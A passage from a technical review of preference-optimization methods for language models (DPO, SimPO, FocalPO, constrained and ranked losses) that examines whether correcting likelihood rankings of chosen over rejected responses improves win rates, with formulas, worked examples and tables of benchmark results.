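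Very large differences in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses went with worse generated responses, especially for DPO and IPO after about 1,000 steps. The best checkpoints were usually in the middle of the range, rather than where the chosen responses were most likely and the rejected ones least likely. The 35-billion-parameter model is considerably larger than those in most of the 2024 work on ranking accuracy, so the problem isn't confined to very small models. The evaluation is hard to check because it relies on a closed reward model and 433 private prompts.

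### A lower loss with a lower win rate

The loss does register the size of a margin, but it predicted win rates no better than accuracy did. Zhang and Ranganath offer a theoretical explanation. They say that an objective has win-rate correspondence if any improvement in the objective means a higher win rate:

$$\mathcal{O}(\theta)>\mathcal{O}(\theta')\;\Rightarrow\;\text{win rate}(\theta)>\text{win rate}(\theta')$$

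This property is stronger than sharing RLHF's optimal policy because it also covers the imperfect policies that a developer has to compare. DPO shares RLHF's optimal policy under the usual assumptions.

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why DPO lacks the property. First, a fixed dataset gives the wrong weight to responses the policy now writes, as in the three-response example. Sampling the pairs from the initial model doesn't solve this, because the policy then changes. Second, the DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict raters' choices, and a policy can predict those choices better while writing worse responses. This second problem remains even if every pair compares a fresh response from the policy with one from the reference model.

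One of their counterexamples has three responses, A, B and C, and a beta of 1. In it, 90% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, so under the Bradley-Terry model 93% prefer A to C.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| Lower-loss policy | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Higher-loss policy | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 70% | 0.86 |

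The policy with the lower loss wins slightly less often and has moved slightly further from the reference model, so it is worse on both terms of the RLHF objective. The other policy has a higher loss mainly because its implicit rewards predict that 97% of raters prefer B to C, when only 60% do. This comparison accounts for 40% of its loss. But the rewards still rank B above C, as most raters do, and almost never writing C does not lower the policy's win rate.

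The win rates here differ by only about one percentage point. A second example has a much larger difference, but its printed losses and win rates don't match the stated probabilities. Recalculated from those probabilities, the loss and win rate are 0.69 and 51% for one policy, and 0.86 and 78% for the other. The conclusion still holds, but the policy with the 78% win rate has a higher loss than before training, so DPO would be unlikely to produce it.

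In both examples, the policy with the higher win rate also ranks more of the three possible pairs correctly. The examples are therefore evidence against using the loss to choose between policies, but not against using accuracy. The evidence against accuracy is the displaced policy, which ranks its training pair correctly but mostly generates other responses.

An objective with win-rate correspondence doesn't guarantee good results either. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B with several objectives that target win rate directly, including RLHF. RLHF fell well short of the win rate its optimal policy should reach, and replacing the learned reward model with the true preference judge didn't help. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of optimizing these objectives.

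### When a falling chosen probability does no harm

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some decline in the chosen responses' probability is necessary for improvement in the standard DPO pipeline. Their best summarization runs had moderately negative chosen rewards. This evidence from general training is a reason not to assume, based on the refusal experiment, that developers should always prevent the decline, for instance with an added supervised loss.

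A policy can improve while its average log-probability on chosen responses falls, because chosen responses are only better than their rejected partners, and some are mediocre. Suppose half the chosen responses to a type of prompt are excellent and half are mediocre, and the reference model writes both kinds equally often. A policy that writes the excellent kind 90% of the time is better. The log-probability of an excellent response rises by 0.59 nats and that of a mediocre one falls by 1.61, so the average over chosen responses drops by about 0.5 nats.

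Tang and colleagues saw the same decline in online training, which produced their best policies. They found that the chosen responses in the original dataset became less likely in every type of run, with the steepest fall in offline training. They say this fall doesn't mean offline training has failed to learn. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction tuning, since DPO has improved many models there.

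Shi and colleagues' results suggest that some displacement might help a model. Their policies wrote more varied text when the chosen responses were somewhat less likely, and early in training this was associated with better responses. However, policies that gave the chosen responses higher probability did better on factual questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A developer who mainly needs a model to recall facts may therefore want less displacement than one who needs a model to handle open-ended requests.

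Opinion in 2026 remains divided on how serious displacement is. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for DPO and related methods, while *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* repeats the view that it is harmful only when probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning. These positions are compatible if the first concerns the risk and the second the typical case. The harm depends on which responses gain probability. The chosen responses' log-probability cannot show this, because it falls whether the displacement is harmful or not.

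Shi and colleagues propose a partial test that needs no judge. At each step, they measure the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly among them. In their DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose at first, as the chosen responses lost some of their lead over reasonable alternatives. It later began to fall, often when response quality peaked. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while quality fell, and the warning sign was a drop in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. Neither signal would necessarily detect a model that moves confidently from refusing to complying, so safety training still needs a direct check of what the model writes.

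## Whether changing the objective or the data corrects rankings and improves responses

If wrong rankings make DPO models' responses worse, training that corrects the rankings should also improve the responses. Several research groups have changed the loss or the training pairs with this in mind. Nearly all report win rates, but fewer report accuracy, and those that do often report implicit-reward accuracy, which can rise while the raw rankings stay wrong.

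### Ranking without a reference model

The most direct change is to take the reference gap out of the loss. Meng and colleagues did this in 2024 with SimPO, which compares the policy's average log-probabilities per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\ell_\theta(y_l)-\mu\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\mu$ is the target margin by which the chosen response should lead the rejected one. Beta only sets the scale, since there is no reference model to stay close to. Values of 2 to 2.5 for beta and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\mu$ generally worked well.

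A pair's length-normalized ranking is now correct when its loss is below $\log(1+e^{\mu})$, which is the same for every pair and equals 1.313 at a target margin of 1. In the running example, the chosen and rejected responses start with average log-probabilities of -1.09 and -1.10 per token. At a beta of 2 the loss is 1.300, just below the threshold. Meeting the target margin would require the chosen response to lead by 0.5 nats per token, or roughly 50 nats over a response of this length.

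A pair can meet SimPO's target margin, which compares average log-probability per token, and still be misranked by raw probability. If a chosen response of 180 tokens averages -1 nats per token and a rejected response of four tokens averages -2, the pair meets the margin comfortably, but the rejected response's total log-probability is 172 nats higher. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that a SimPO-trained Llama 3 8B misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs by raw probability.

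SimPO improves the length-normalized ranking. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO had a higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO's reward is the scaled average log-probability and DPO's is the implicit reward, so SimPO's average log-probabilities predicted the labels better than DPO's implicit rewards did. DPO's own average log-probabilities were near chance even on training pairs.

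The responses improved too. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The rates are length-controlled, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. In the "base" setups, the researchers fine-tuned the model themselves and trained it on UltraFeedback. In the "instruct" setups, they started from a released chat model and used pairs it had generated.

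| Objective | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO without target margin | 16.8 | 30.9 | | |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 | | |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
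| Contrastive preference optimization | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |

The version without length normalization is the most informative because its loss directly compares raw log-probabilities, as raw ranking accuracy does. The loss resembles the one Chen and colleagues used without the reference term, but adds a target margin. This version did clearly worse than DPO, and its responses were long and repetitive. Meng and colleagues explain that when the chosen response is longer, the model has to inflate the probability of long text to rank it first. The rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO. They don't report this version's raw ranking accuracy, so the loss may also have failed to correct many rankings.

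The methods in the last three rows also rank probabilities without a reference model. RRHF compares averages, the other two compare sums, and all three add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. None beats DPO on this measure in any setup. Removing the reference model is therefore not enough to beat DPO, and SimPO's advantage depends on how it handles length and on its target margin.

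Meng and colleagues varied the target margin within a single method. As they raised it, held-out accuracy under length-normalized ranking kept rising, but response quality, measured by win rate, improved and then declined. Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

Other groups have found a less consistent lead for SimPO. *FocalPO* and a study by Yang and colleagues both used the same set of self-generated pairs to train the instruct version of Llama 3 8B. *FocalPO* reports length-controlled win rates of 53.7% for SimPO and 48.2% for DPO, while Yang and colleagues report 25.9% and 25.1%. Without length control, the two methods tie in *FocalPO*, and DPO leads by about a point in Yang and colleagues' study. DPO's length-controlled win rate in *FocalPO* is nearly double its rate in the other study, so win rates are only comparable within one paper, and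 sometimes only within one table.

### What the reference model was protecting against

Removing the reference model also removes the penalty for moving away from it. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, worked out what objective remains. Apart from its length normalization and target margin, SimPO follows from a version of RLHF that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability widely. If $\eta$ is the weight of this bonus, the optimal policy is

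$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

This policy no longer depends on the reference model, so it ranks every pair exactly as the reward does. Its idealized ranking accuracy is therefore 100% for any weight.

The same policy could generate almost entirely random text. Suppose a good answer has a reward 10 higher than any random string of 100 tokens, and the bonus has a weight of 0.1. The good answer is then about $10^{43}$ times as probable as any one of those strings. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ such strings, so even if there were $10^{100}$ equally good answers, the random strings together would take nearly all the probability. The KL penalty prevents this because the reference model gives random strings very little probability.

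In practice, training starts from a sensible model and stays far from this optimum. Meng and colleagues found that models trained with SimPO stayed reasonably close to their starting points. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models, but warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy bonus in online training, using Pythia models on the TL;DR summarization task with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, models of all three sizes quickly overoptimized, whereas training with a KL penalty was stable. At $10^{-7}$, the 1-billion-parameter model improved, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

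These were single runs of an online method, so they don't contradict SimPO's good results on fixed pairs. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin partly substitute for a reference model. If they are right, SimPO may be less safe when the training pairs keep changing.

### Adding a margin to the DPO loss

A less drastic change keeps the reference model and raises the target that the policy has to reach. In constrained preference optimization, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a higher log-ratio on the training pairs. The optimal policy for this objective has no simple closed form, but its optimality condition leads to a loss with an extra margin. Because that margin depends on the unknown optimal policy, they substitute the reference model's probabilities:

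$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta(\Delta+c)-\lambda\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the policy's log-ratio, $c$ is the reference gap and $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary DPO.

The formula as written can't apply to whole-response probabilities. In the running example, with the $\lambda$ of 0.25 that Yang and colleagues use, the margin would be about $10^{51}$, and the gradient wouldn't fade on any pair. Average per-token probabilities would give a more sensible margin of about 1.5. The gradient weight when the two responses are equally probable would then be 0.62, compared with 0.27 for DPO.

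The margin is also symmetric in the two responses, so it would be the same if the chosen response, rather than the rejected one, were 10 nats more likely under the reference model. It grows when both responses are unlikely under the reference model, whether or not the model ranks them correctly. The method therefore strengthens the push on nearly every pair and doesn't single out the pairs that the reference model misranks.

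Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent. The judge changes partway through because the provider had withdrawn the original.

| Reference model | Judge | DPO | Constrained preference optimization | DPO with clipped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4 Turbo | 25.09 | 26.57 | |
| Original | GPT-4.1 | | 33.97 | 23.86 |
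| Fine-tuned on rejected responses, 20% of data | GPT-4.1 | 17.23 | 27.60 | |
| Fine-tuned on rejected responses, 30% of data | GPT-4.1 | 15.48 | 27.35 | |
| Fine-tuned on rejected responses, 40% of data | GPT-4.1 | 15.98 | 24.34 | |

With the original reference model, constrained preference optimization scores 1.5 points higher than DPO, but each score has a sampling error of about 3 points. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, gives better evidence. Constrained preference optimization won 32.6% of its comparisons on that benchmark and DPO won 28.9%, and their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap.

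The advantage is much larger, at 8 to 12 points, when the reference model has learned to imitate rejected responses. The partial ranking evidence from the same runs also favors constrained preference optimization, because fewer pairs stalled in the wrong order than under DPO. These results are the strongest evidence that correcting rankings improves responses. However, the researchers had deliberately given the reference model a tendency toward worse answers, and a stronger push away from such a model would help even if individual rankings didn't matter.

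Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO degrades under a bad reference model while their method remains robust, but the table supports only part of this. It has no DPO score with the original reference model and the newer judge, so the apparent drop from 25.09% to 17.23% mixes a change of model with a change of judge. Under a single judge, their own method fell from 33.97% to between 24% and 28%, which is a real loss but still well above DPO.

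The clipped reference is the cleanest test of whether the reference model's wrong rankings are the cause. Yang and colleagues kept the DPO loss but set the reference model's log-ratio to zero whenever it was negative. In the running example, this changes the reference log-ratio from -10 to 0, so the loss measures progress on the pair from a tie, as it did when Chen and colleagues removed the reference term. Clipping does not affect pairs that the reference model ranks correctly.

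This targeted correction scored 10 points lower than constrained preference optimization. Without a DPO score from the same judge, it is unclear whether clipping helps or hurts compared with ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues take the result as a sign that their margin does more than prevent negative targets. Their margin doesn't depend on whether the reference ranking is wrong, so much of its benefit may have little to do with correcting wrong rankings. They don't report ranking accuracy for either method on the original reference model, which would help settle this.

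The result also gives reason to doubt their second proposal, which they analyze but don't test. It sets a minimum log-ratio for each pair and adds a margin only when the reference model's log-ratio is below that minimum. With a minimum of zero and a sharp cutoff, this is the same as the clipped-reference loss, although it looks like a more precise remedy.

The main results may slightly overstate the method's performance because they use $\lambda = 0.25$, the value that scored best on the same benchmark. The method is sensitive to $\lambda$, with scores of about 26% at 0.10 and 0.15, and between 31% and 34% from 0.20 upward.

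### Giving more weight to some pairs

Another approach keeps the target and changes how much each pair counts. *FocalPO* reduces DPO's emphasis on pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order by multiplying the loss by a power of the preference probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FocalPO}}=-p^{\kappa}\log p,\qquad p=\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta+c)\big)$$

The exponent $\kappa$ is 0.05. The paper also tests a factor of $(1-p)$, which gives more weight to wrongly ordered pairs. This did worse than DPO, while emphasizing correctly ordered pairs did better. With the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.7% for FocalPO and 48.2% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, the rates were 22.5% and 20.6%, respectively.

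The gradient weights show that the two tests differ greatly in strength, so these results don't necessarily mean that developers should stop trying to correct wrong rankings.

| Reward margin | DPO | Emphasis on correct pairs | Emphasis on wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| +3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.004 |

FocalPO changes the weighting only mildly. It still gives a pair with a margin of -3 more weight than a pair with a margin of 0, and it barely changes the weight of well-ordered pairs. The opposite version cuts the weight of well-ordered pairs by about 90%, so it may have done worse because it nearly stopped learning from them. The results support giving badly misordered pairs less weight, but they are weaker evidence that correcting misordered pairs is harmful in general.

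They also concern implicit rewards, which start out equal for every pair, so FocalPO initially treats all pairs alike, however badly the reference model ranks them. A pair counts as wrong only if its log-ratio has fallen since training began, as it had for the VPN pair in Chen and colleagues' experiments. FocalPO therefore gives less weight to pairs whose log-ratios have been lowered by other updates. *FocalPO* reports no ranking accuracy in its main results, so they don't show whether the better responses came with more or fewer correct raw rankings.

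Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did nearly the opposite with the data. They scored each pair with a separate DPO-trained model and kept the 10% with the lowest reward margins. They used the signed margin, so pairs the scoring model misranked came first. They then trained a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, on the selected pairs. The table gives its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

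| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Lowest 10% by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data by 0.9 to 1.3 points on every dataset. Each difference is within sampling error, but the consistency across datasets suggests a small real advantage. On Skywork, a random tenth also did better than the full dataset, so part of the selected pairs' gain there came from training on less data.

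Qi and colleagues justify the selection by arguing that pairs with small margins have large gradients. This is true for the scoring model, but every pair has the same gradient weight of one half when the new model starts training. The argument therefore doesn't explain why the new model would learn more from these pairs.

The result seems to conflict with FocalPO and with the experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which the hardest pairs made Mistral 7B worse. Qi and colleagues tested a selection method that they attribute to Gao and colleagues, and it did no better than a random tenth on any dataset. However, Gao and colleagues got their best results by keeping 64% or 81% of the pairs, far more than a tenth. The measures of difficulty also differ. A pair that one aligned model misorders may not be hard for another model, while FocalPO responds to the errors of the model being trained.

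Qi and colleagues report win rates for their DPO models in the main results, but not ranking accuracy. They do report accuracy for separate reward models trained on the same selections. These were more accurate than reward models trained on a random tenth of the pairs on all four datasets, but less accurate than those trained on all pairs on three of the four. The DPO models trained on the selections did about as well as those trained on all pairs, or better, on every dataset. So the data that produced the most accurate reward models didn't always produce the best responses, which fits what Tang and colleagues saw when they replaced the fixed pairs with fresh ones.

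### Margins based on meaning

Two sets of losses published in 2026 aim at ranking more explicitly, and their developers measured both accuracy and win rate. Mohri and Zhong follow up their theoretical case for margins by arguing that one fixed margin is too strict for responses that mean nearly the same thing. Their structure-aware DPO makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta+c)-s\,d(y_w,y_l)\big)$$

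Here $d$ is the distance between the two responses' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning), and $s$ is a scaling factor. In the experiments, $s$ was about 3.4 and the average margin was about 0.7.

On UltraFeedback test pairs, a Llama 3 8B model trained this way correctly ranked 79.0% of pairs with clearly different responses, compared with 76.6% for DPO. On the most similar fifth of pairs, it correctly ranked 70.0%, compared with 59.0% for DPO. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy rose by about 2 points, and the new model's responses beat the DPO model's in 58.5% of comparisons. PairRM, a small preference model, judged responses to 200 prompts, so the margin of error for that win rate is about 7 points.

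Accuracy and win rate both improved here, but the accuracy was measured on the implicit reward. The method probably does little for raw rankings. With the beta of 1 that Mohri and Zhong used, an average margin of 0.7 raises the target log-ratio by 0.7 nats, which would move the target in the running example from -10 to -9.3.

The method also doesn't relax DPO's objective, which has no margin. In a test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, DPO separated the implicit rewards by about 1.7, while the new loss separated them by about 6.3. Mohri and Zhong present this as better convergence, since the final loss was much lower. But forcing near-identical responses apart caused the harmful displacement that Razin and colleagues found.

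Mohri and Zhong also tried losses that penalize a missed margin more steeply. With a required margin of 1 on HH-RLHF, final accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for a cubic hinge loss. They report no win rates for these models, but in the comparison by Meng and colleagues, IPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four setups. The experiments are too different to combine, but they give no reason to expect that near-perfect accuracy would produce better responses.

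### Training on full rankings

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, come closest to a direct test, because they measured ranking with the policy's own average log-probabilities. They collected five responses to each prompt from models of varying ability, ranked them with a reward model and kept only the prompts with clear differences between neighboring ranks. Their losses raise the implicit rewards of higher-ranked responses and lower those of lower-ranked ones. For just two responses, the two main versions are

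$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l))-\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w))\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RKL}}=e^{-\hat r(x,y_w)}+\hat r(x,y_l)$$

The names refer to total variation and reverse KL, two measures of the difference between distributions. The ranking still depends on the reference model. Haldar and colleagues prove that the best policy's raw probabilities follow the ranking if beta is no larger than the smallest ratio of the learned reward difference to the reference gap. In the running example, this condition requires a reward difference of at least 1 when beta is 0.1, the same as for DPO.

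The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Ranking accuracy is length-normalized and measured on held-out prompts. GPT-4.1 mini judged each trained model against the untrained base model on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The first two methods are earlier ways of training on rankings, and Plackett-Luce DPO is the standard extension of DPO to more than two responses.

| Objective | Ranking accuracy | Win rate against base model |
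|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.6% | |
| Mallows-RCPO | 51.9% | 58.8% |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| Total variation | 55.4% | 81.2% |
| Reverse KL | 56.6% | 70.1% |

The two new losses had higher ranking accuracy and win rates than the older methods, so ranking accuracy is useful for telling the two groups apart. But it doesn't identify the best model. Reverse KL has the highest ranking accuracy, while total variation has a win rate 11 points higher, and both differences are too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The accuracies are also low for such high win rates, since a model that orders barely 55% of pairs correctly can still write responses that beat the base model's four times out of five.

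Beating an untrained base model doesn't require fine judgments of quality. In examples published by Haldar and colleagues, the base model refuses to answer one harmless question and answers another in one line, while the Plackett-Luce model repeats a passage until it reaches the length limit. A method that mainly teaches a model to answer fully and stop before the length limit could raise the win rate a lot without changing how the model ranks existing responses.

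Ordinary DPO on pairs from the same rankings also improved the order a little. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rank correlation with the reward model's order, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.439 to 0.448 with DPO and to 0.486 with total variation. The base model already ranked 67.9% of pairs correctly, so a capable model can do much better than chance when the responses differ clearly in quality. Haldar and colleagues give no win rate for ordinary DPO, but they report that Plackett-Luce DPO improved the rank correlation of Llama 3.1 8B, while the trained model won only 48.6% of comparisons with its base model.
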